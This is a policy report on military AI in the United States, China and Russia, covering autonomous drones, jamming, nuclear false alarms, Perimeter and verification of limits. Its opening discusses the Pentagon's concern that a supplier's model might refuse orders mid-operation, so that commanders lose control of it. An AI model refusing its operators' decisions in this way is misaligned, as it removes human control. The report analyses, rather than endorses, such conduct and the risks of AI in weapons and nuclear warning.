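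The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about control too. If a model refused an order during an operation because its maker had trained it to, commanders would have lost control of it in the ordinary sense. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But the department could have chosen another supplier, as the district judge pointed out, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. By taking the harsher course, the department showed its remaining suppliers that they may lose all their military business if they raise a doubt about reliability. The June memorandum adds to that pressure by directing officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy.

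Competition among suppliers worked against Anthropic as well. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised its concerns. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, thinks relying on a single model was a mistake because the best one changes from month to month. He is right about relying on one model, but frequent switching leaves staff less time to learn each model's faults.

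### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots, as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Soldiers and engineers would change designs together in quick cycles, and more of the money and decisions would be closer to the front. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component.

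The team's leaders set out their timetable in a one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. The leaders write that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

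Hegseth announced a smaller change than the command's name suggests. Many of the drones a modern army needs have a pilot, and creating a command doesn't authorise any weapon to choose its own targets. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that each drone should cost less than whatever it destroys or whatever the enemy uses to stop it. The quoted mission doesn't mention testing or human judgment, but their omission from a single page on deadlines is weak evidence that the command will neglect them.

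How the command treats testers will matter more. Close contact between soldiers and engineers could make weapons safer. But if the same four-star officer buys the drones, sends them into battle and is responsible for how fast they arrive, someone outside that chain of command needs the power to say a drone isn't ready. The directive's reviews provide this check for weapons that count as autonomous. An independent testing office would provide it for the rest, but Hegseth halved that office.

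### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military theorists divide modern war into three eras. Mechanised war depended on engines, and "informatized" war on networks that connect sensors to weapons. In "intelligentized" war (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), AI would also help interpret the battlefield, choose a plan and coordinate unmanned forces. The official English version of China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Neither text specifies how much a machine may decide, and China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09.

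Some Chinese officers expected early on that people would struggle to keep up with the speed of combat. In 2016 Chen Hanghui of the army's command college wrote of a coming battlefield "singularity", when human thinking could no longer match that speed. The American analyst Elsa Kania, who brought the phrase to Western readers, treated it as a sign that China might hand over more decisions to machines than the United States would. But this was one officer's forecast, and other Chinese writers still cite Mao's principle that people, more than weapons, decide wars.

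The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to want people, not machines, making military decisions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders throughout it. A drone swarm that picks its own targets would be outside that supervision, and in a crisis over Taiwan it could start a fight the leadership didn't want. By January 2026 Xi had removed or placed under investigation five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission appointed in 2022. He evidently doesn't fully trust even his most senior generals, so he seems unlikely to let weapons operate without close human control.

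Distrust of officers can also make AI more attractive to leaders, because software that sends information straight to the centre lets them bypass several layers of command. AI may also appear to make up for inexperience, since China has not fought a major war since 1979. PLA newspapers have long criticised the "five incapables", commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An officer with those failings would be poorly placed to overrule the software's recommendations. The Party could therefore keep tight control of the military while the people using the software have only weak control over it.

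### What Chinese officers worry about

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors and secure networks that military AI needs, or that its AI would be trustworthy enough in combat. Some also feared that AI could escalate a crisis. Because these experts were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists, their articles are more informative than speeches for foreigners. They may still exaggerate the problems, since researchers seeking funding have reason to describe obstacles as serious.

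In July 2025 three writers in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots used as weapons could kill indiscriminately and expose their users to legal charges and moral condemnation. They called for research on ethics and law. The newspaper wouldn't have printed this if the subject were forbidden, but an opinion article doesn't bind anyone who buys or uses weapons.

Researchers at China's National Defense University built an AI to play the supreme commander in large computer wargames, because senior officers rarely have time for the role. They described the system in a Chinese journal in 2024. They limited its memory so that it would forget some things, as a person does. According to the *South China Morning Post*, they confined it to the laboratory because only people may hold command in the PLA. The restriction is encouraging, but officers who have practised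 against such a system for years may come to value its judgment in real planning.

### Contracts, exercises and the parade

Purchase notices give a better idea of what the PLA wants than theory does. CSET researchers studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found the PLA buying software for drones, intelligence analysis, maintenance, simulation and target recognition. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by another CSET team, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The repeat winners included many young companies with no reported state ownership as well as the big state arms firms. China, like the United States, is turning to civilian suppliers for speed. No Chinese supplier has had a public dispute like Anthropic's, and one that tried to bar the military from a particular use of its model would have little hope of winning in court.

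These notices have serious gaps. The most sensitive contracts are secret, the notices seldom describe how a person will supervise the product, and the product may never reach a combat unit.

Since 2025 the notices have also mentioned language models. In October of that year Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders that referred to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would take a team of planners 48 hours. The claim doesn't show that the assessments were right, and no officer could check more than a handful of them before acting. Reuters couldn't establish how much of what it found had become working equipment.

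Exercises and tests add a little evidence. In 2024 Chinese troops took robot dogs with rifles on their backs to a joint exercise in Cambodia, where journalists at the opening saw them walk but not shoot. In January 2026 state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If 200 drones each found one target within ten minutes, that soldier would have an average of three seconds to consider each target. But the drones might have been flying in formation or following a fixed plan, and one supervisor could be enough for that. The broadcast didn't show who would approve an attack.

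At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed uncrewed submarines and helicopters, jet-powered combat drones and robot "wolves", many of them on trucks. The parade showed that uncrewed weapons are a priority and that China had built full-size vehicles for several designs. It couldn't show whether the drones choose their own targets, because an autonomous drone on a truck looks the same as one that needs human orders.

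### How jamming rewards autonomy

Russia has the clearest battlefield reason to let weapons choose their own targets. A pilot flying a small attack drone sends it commands by radio and steers by the video it sends back. Jammers drown these signals in noise. A jammer beside the target has an advantage as the drone approaches, because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the pilot's. Even without jamming, a drone diving towards a vehicle in hilly terrain may drop out of the pilot's line of sight.

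Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and Russian drone pilots face it too.

How much autonomy would help depends on where the jamming begins. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the pilot picks a tank on the screen before the picture fails, an onboard computer only has to keep that tank in view and steer towards it. This is terminal guidance, and the Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Ukraine used a version of it in June 2025 to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the targets, but the drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal.

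If jamming covers the whole ten kilometres, the pilot loses contact with the drone for six minutes and never sees the target. The drone has to navigate by itself, usually by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, and the army must either give it a fixed point to hit or let it select a target. A fixed point is of little use against moving vehicles, so wide jamming gives armies a reason to use drones that select targets themselves.

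In a 2025 study of Ukraine's drones, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Few commanders would turn that down, but people had already chosen the targets, so the figures don't show whether drones can choose targets well.

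Armies can also counter jamming by hopping between frequencies or putting a relay drone closer to the attacking drone. In the example above, a relay 2 kilometres from the drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 400 to 16. Since 2024 Russian units have also flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and returns a clear picture. Radio jammers cannot break this connection. The fibre usually limits range to 10 or 20 kilometres, can snag, and adds weight that reduces the explosives a drone can carry, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

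### What recovered drones show

The V2U is the best-documented case of possible target selection by a Russian drone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that recovered examples contained a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, an American module designed to run AI in robots. It said the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images, supported by only one satellite receiver. Ukrainian observers also reported groups of V2Us with differently coloured wings, which might help the drones recognise one another.

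These parts would suit a drone that selects targets, but also one that only navigates by camera and tracks a target someone else has picked. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the software, the list of objects it recognises and the settings for a particular flight. Ukrainian intelligence may have some of this, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check. It also has an interest in alarming Ukraine's allies and exposing the trade in foreign parts.

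Other wrecks suggest continued human control. Investigators have found Nvidia modules in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition in use since before the V2U, but videos of its attacks show an operator's screen with a marker showing when a target is locked. Some Geran drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, now carry cameras and AI processors. A Ukrainian general suggested in 2025 that one of these could make its own decisions. Yet several recovered Gerans also had radio modems that can send video back and receive commands, which a weapon meant to work alone would not need. Russia seems to be trying both autonomy and better radio links, and using whichever works.

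The computing hardware for autonomous weapons is easy to get. A basic development kit for the Jetson Orin cost about $250 at the end of 2024, and sanctions haven't kept such modules out of Russian weapons. Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was using American-built AI to make "killer drones" and cyberattack tools. Leading the race for frontier models may therefore do less than expected to help the United States keep autonomy from Russia.

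### Russia's rules and workshops

Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022 and approved a policy on AI weapons the same year. Russia's stated position is that people must keep control of such weapons and that each state may decide how. It counts limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack as forms of control. These limits resemble the ones Horowitz recommends, but Russia has published no procedure comparable to the Pentagon's, which involves named officials, two reviews and required tests. There is no public information on whether the V2U passed any review.

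Russia has reorganised its drone forces faster than it has changed its published rules. In 2024 it founded Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends its own units to the front, and by November 2025 it had formed a separate branch for unmanned forces. Volunteer workshops and small firms also supply drones directly to soldiers. These suppliers can fix faults within days because soldiers can contact them directly. They can also send untested targeting software to the front without any official deciding to accept the risk, and ministry documents would not show this loosening of control.

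The war has weakened Russia's tradition of centralised command in small units, because jamming and the need for speed put officers who wait for permission at a disadvantage. Officers used to that tradition might otherwise be expected to distrust a drone that acts without permission. A drone with one warhead and half an hour of battery life can do only limited damage by itself, so releasing it looks like a minor decision to a company commander. The V2U is not evidence that Moscow would accept similar independence in a long-range missile, and Perimeter, the Cold War system for ordering nuclear retaliation after a surprise attack, belongs to a different chain of command.

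### Which pressures the three countries share

All three governments want to move faster because they fear falling behind, and all now depend on civilian technology that improves more quickly than their militaries can test it. All three also have to deal with jamming, though only Russia faces it every day. American and Chinese planners expect to lose radio and satellite links in a war over Taiwan, so both have reason to study how drones in Ukraine operate without them.

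Some of the strongest pressures, however, come from each country's own circumstances. In the United States, political leaders have made speed of adoption a measure of success and treated a supplier's doubts about reliability as a question of loyalty. China's leaders distrust their officers, which can lead them to restrict military AI or to rely on it. Russia loses so many drones that even one with poor target recognition may be better than one that crashes. Competition with another great power explains only part of this pressure. Hegseth's orders would lose much of their justification if China slowed down, but a Russian drone unit would want the same autonomy whatever Washington and Beijing agreed, because Ukraine is jamming its drones.

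The evidence of restraint also differs between the three countries. In the United States, it is mainly rules that outsiders can read, such as the directive's reviews and the reports owed to Congress, but a new secretary or an urgent waiver can set many of them aside. In China, the evidence is officers' writings and the Party's insistence that people stay in command, and foreigners would find it hard to detect if that restraint ended. Russia's fibre-optic drones and video links may be the most concrete sign that a military under pressure will keep a person in control when it has a practical way to do so, though this restraint lasts only while the cable or radio works better than the software.

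Public evidence that weapons have become more autonomous is strongest for Russia, while evidence that officials have relaxed the procedures around them is strongest for the United States. The public record makes China's ambitions clear but supports almost no confident conclusions about its practice. If American planners assume the worst about that practice, they will find reasons to drop their own safeguards, and Chinese planners can do the same after reading Hegseth's speeches.

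## Could a failure of AI lead to nuclear war?

Worst-case assumptions about a rival are most dangerous when they concern nuclear weapons. As far as the public knows, none of the three governments has given a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons, but AI could still contribute to a nuclear war even if people make every decision. Software could report an attack that isn't happening, or give a president a wrong assessment or too few options. An AI-controlled cyberattack or drone strike could hit a rival's nuclear forces by mistake. A government that feared AI had helped a rival find its missiles could also fire them early. No AI system is known to have caused a nuclear alarm, so the closest evidence comes from older computers.

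### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed data from America's warning satellites and radars. It sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live display, as Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell it was a simulation. But other command posts also received some data straight from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars were working normally and had detected none.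 Brown wrote that officials conclusively dismissed the alarm in under six minutes.

Brown wanted to reassure the president, but other evidence is less comforting. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. A later Archive release indicates that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by phone at 3 am that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. The Archive dates this episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

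Just before 2:30 am on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, found that officers dismissed the alarm within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing and the missile counts followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

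Investigators blamed the false alarm on a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. NORAD later added a display and changed the format of its test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Fixing the chip and the related testing problems cost more than $16 million, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

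Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, but GAO later testified that the forces came "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or alongside Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was possible, since the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in training in March 1980. The projected path of one was unusual enough that senior American officers held an emergency conference.

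In both alarms the fault was in equipment other than the sensors, and officers caught it because they could see data that hadn't passed through that equipment. AI could weaken this protection. A model that merges satellite and radar data into one estimate would help an officer with minutes to decide, but if every command post saw only that estimate, one fault would mislead them all. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure among the main factors that determine nuclear risk.

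### Petrov's alarm

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from the satellites themselves, so Stanislav Petrov couldn't dismiss it by looking at their original data. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, describes a siren and a red screen that flashed "launch". The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Such signals attract attention but also encourage automation bias. Petrov nevertheless reported that the alarm was false.

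Less probably depended on Petrov than popular accounts suggest when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of Soviet and Russian forces, radars normally had to confirm the satellites' warning before the leader could send a launch order, and there were no missiles for the radars to detect.

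Specialists disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed warning. According to *The Structure and Operations*, one of the main Soviet options was to launch before the enemy's missiles landed. Other specialists think the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov couldn't know how his superiors would react, so his decision still took courage.

### How much an alarm proves

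Most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough, even when the warning system is very good. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack has a one in a million chance on a given day, and that the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten million days, it would give about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so an alarm would signal a real attack about 1 per cent of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with other invented figures.

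| Chance of an attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000, as in a grave crisis | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two independent sensors must agree, each wrong 1 day in 10,000 | 99% |

Making the system ten times more accurate helps much less than adding a second, independent sensor. But if a shared fault sets off both sensors on one day in 100,000, the last figure drops from 99 to about 9 per cent.

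False alarms were more frequent in reality than in the illustration, where one occurs about every 27 years. Hart and Goldwater counted four alerts in the 18 months to June 1980 that were serious enough to bring in senior officers, an average of one every 137 days. If the daily chance of an attack was one in a million, such an alert had about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being real.

The third row shows why an alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. Whether leaders believe an alarm depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand, so the same signal from the same machine now looks convincing. If they wrongly put that chance at 1 in 1,000, they will be almost certain the alarm is real when it is almost certainly false.

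### Whether AI would improve warning

American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that software doesn't get tired and could give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch sooner. By Gates's account, Brzezinski expected Carter to have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so even two extra minutes would help. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would fully automate warning, because they want control of their most destructive weapons and know that algorithms can fail.

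Training such software is difficult because there are no records of a nuclear attack, though there are many of harmless detections. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor detections or changes to the sensors. AI could learn to recognise sunlight and rockets falling out of orbit from data like these, but it would have to learn what an attack looks like from simulations. If the designers of the simulation guessed wrong about an enemy's plan, the software might miss a real attack or mistake something else for one.

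More accurate software might also leave officers less able to question it. Besides the routine conferences, American officers held 147 others in those 18 months to judge possible threats to North America, about one every four days. This gave them regular practice in questioning alarms. If AI handled all those cases and let through one false alarm in several decades, most officers would finish their careers without seeing one. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and finally about as much as it deserves. Officers may see too few false nuclear alarms to reach that last stage.

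AI also cannot make up for missing sensors. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian forces, counts four warning satellites that may have been working in January 2026 and says reliable detection would probably need ten. A December 2025 post in Podvig's *Russian Nuclear Forces* said one appeared operational, though a later post was less pessimistic. Software could get more out of the remaining data, but if it filled the gaps with guesses, officers would need to know which parts were guesses.

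### Wrong assessments and missing options

The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A program like VRYAN could make leaders more likely to believe a warning of missiles in flight, though VRYAN itself gave no such warning.

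A modern model could make a similar mistake more persuasively. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship to show why having a human in the loop is not enough. People still controlled the final decision in that case, but for a time they acted on the false report.

AI could also mislead a president by leaving out an option. Suppose software ranks twelve responses to a warning and shows the president only the top three, all of them missile strikes. The president is free to choose among them but may never hear about the fourth, which is to ready the bombers and wait for radar data. Strategic Air Command began with a similar step in June 1980, and crews could reverse it by switching off their engines. Language models have given conflicting advice in simulated crises, so another run might have ranked waiting first.

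### Attacks that reach nuclear forces

Some satellites, radars and communication lines serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose an American AI agent has orders to disable Russian air defences and follows a network connection into a missile-warning radar. Russian officers would find an intruder in the system they rely on to detect a nuclear attack, and they couldn't tell whether it was there by mistake. According to *The Structure and Operations*, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system.

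Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The results suggest that restraint can fail when a rival's command system looks vulnerable, although these were games and the percentages alone don't show that the hacking caused the attacks.

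Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukrainian operators had chosen those targets, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. In a war between the United States and Russia, if an autonomous American drone mistook a nuclear bomber for a transport plane and attacked it, Russia might see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

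### The fear of losing hidden missiles

A nuclear power can wait during an alarm if it believes that enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks, and all three countries have missile submarines. AI could help find the trucks by combining images from drones and satellites, and the submarines by combining signals from sensors in narrow seas such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

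Horowitz thinks that finding a truck isn't enough to destroy it, because it will have moved before a weapon arrives. Suppose a truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it. The truck could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need more than 44 warheads to cover that area. Continuous tracking would reduce that number only if the attacker could also redirect its warheads in flight.

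The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would miss five on average and have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. Submarines are even harder to destroy, because small underwater drones have limited power and radio waves travel poorly through seawater.

But the country that owns the missiles may not believe such calculations, especially if a rival keeps its AI secret. It could spread its missiles out, which might look like preparation for an attack. It could also plan to launch on warning, or let lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with the leadership. Any of these steps would make a false alarm more dangerous. Horowitz therefore expects states with the least confidence in their ability to retaliate to take the greatest risks with AI.

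### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter because it feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its best-documented part is a set of command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over Russia's missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast a launch order that can fire missiles in silos without any action by their crews. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which a command rocket relayed an order and another missile took off, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993).

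*The Structure and Operations* gives three conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the leader. Equipment must confirm that contact with the leader has been lost, and detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory. The leader must also have given permission beforehand, probably during the crisis. A surviving command centre can then launch using its own codes.

Accounts differ on how much the people in that centre decide. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and wrote that a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. *The Structure and Operations* says the rockets need a human order. Designers had planned an automatic mode that would fire them if nobody cancelled a countdown, but officials rejected it as too dangerous. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, told ABC News in *Russia's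 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that its officers were a "human firewall". Others argue that officers drilled to obey would launch without hesitation.

These accounts are not fully independent. *The Structure and Operations* relies heavily on Blair's later work and says that almost nothing about Russian nuclear command is public. *A Stable Nuclear Future* reports that some former Soviet officials say Perimeter never entered service. Schwartz and Horowitz, like Hoffman, describe a semi-automatic system that passes the decision to officers in a bunker.

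The claim that Perimeter launches nuclear missiles entirely by itself is best treated as rumour, though The Moscow Times (2020) cited reports of it. The system's rockets seem to be in service, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) lists three active launchers at Yurya for the newer Sirena-M, a non-nuclear command missile. We can't tell from the launchers what software the system uses, and no public evidence shows that it includes modern AI.

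Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. Hoffman says its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, who didn't have to fire on a doubtful warning if they knew retaliation would follow anyway. The United States had a less automated way to make sure it could retaliate. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

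### Automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was built for retaliation, but a state might also automate its weapons to make threats more convincing. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. An automated launch system might make a threat believable in the same way, because a computer feels no fear and would back down only if someone had programmed it to.

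Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, while in others an AI system would fire automatically when it detected NATO's attack.

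The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line was lower after the explicit threat, at 45 per cent rather than 54. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points, and that of accidental use by 13 points.

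The automated version in that experiment explicitly stated that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was again more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line.

They used the milder wording again in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

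| Average answer from members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians found the automated threat no more believable than the other explicit threat, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation made the politicians less sure of their estimates or gave them a better excuse for backing down.

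This evidence shows why the strategy is tempting, but not that it works. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real government would struggle to prove that to its enemies. Explicit threats also had a drawback, because they made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to spend on defence. And giving up the ability to back down works only if the other side can still do so. Horowitz himself argues elsewhere that leaders dislike limiting their own options, because they want to control whether a conflict escalates.

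### What the three governments say

The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a person involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice. But the promise still allows AI to prepare a warning as long as a person handles it, and the review doesn't specify what that person must be able to check.

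China has said less about its own systems. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned of strategic miscalculation and damage to global stability (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In its summary of Xi Jinping's September 2026 meeting with President Trump, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control". This statement covers AI in general, while the two countries' 2024 joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these texts specifies what AI may do in China's early-warning systems.

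Russia appears to have made no public statement specifically about AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz name China, France, Britain and the United States as having committed to limit such use, but not Russia. In 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system no matter how advanced it already was, and The Moscow Times' account doesn't mention AI. In 2018 he described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear warhead. Analysts disagree about how close it is to entering service. Once at sea, it could be harder to contact than a missile in a silo, and Russia hasn't explained how a person would call it back.

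## Can limits on military AI be verified?

China's government says that AI must stay under human control, but American officials can't check what happens in Chinese command posts, nor can Chinese officials check American ones. A treaty would need better evidence. It could limit how armed forces use their weapons, what the weapons can do, or how anyone trains and runs the most advanced AI models. Inspectors would have to find out whether a person approved a particular attack to check the first kind of limit, and whether a drone could attack without approval to check the second. Limits on advanced models look easier to check, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

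### Two programs for the same drone

Suppose a treaty allows remotely controlled drones but bans drones that choose their own targets. Inspectors visiting a base can measure each armed drone, open its bomb bay and look for attachment points under its wings. They still can't tell whether the drone needs a person's command to attack, because the same drone can run software that requires one or software that doesn't.

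Inspecting a drone's software would help only briefly. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that an army could upload a different version soon afterwards, and expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive. Inspectors would also learn how the drone recognises its targets, which could show an enemy how to fool it. A human approval step is just as hard to check, since an army could demonstrate it to inspectors and switch it off after they leave. Altmann quotes an American government commission which concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable".

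A broader ban would be easier to check. If a treaty prohibited all uncrewed armed vehicles, inspectors would only have to look for weapon mounts on vehicles with no room for people. But about 40 countries have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give the drones up soon. A treaty could instead cap the number or size of armed drones, both of which inspectors can see. The cap wouldn't keep a person in control, but it would limit the damage from a failure, whatever software the drones carried.

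Testing might also reveal secret development. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots, argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that is difficult to hide. This argument is more convincing for a large swarm than for a single drone with a camera and a small computer. An army can now do much of its testing in a simulator, and an army at war can test its drones in combat.

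### Sealed records of each attack

Inspectors can't establish beforehand that a drone will wait for a person's command, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether it did. When an operator orders a drone to fire a missile, the control console would record what was on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this record.

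A device beside the console then computes a hash of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because all parties would know its design. It stores the hash with the time of the command, say 14:03:07, and sends both to a second glass box on the drone. The second box logs the missile's launch at 14:03:09 and stores a hash of the drone's own data.

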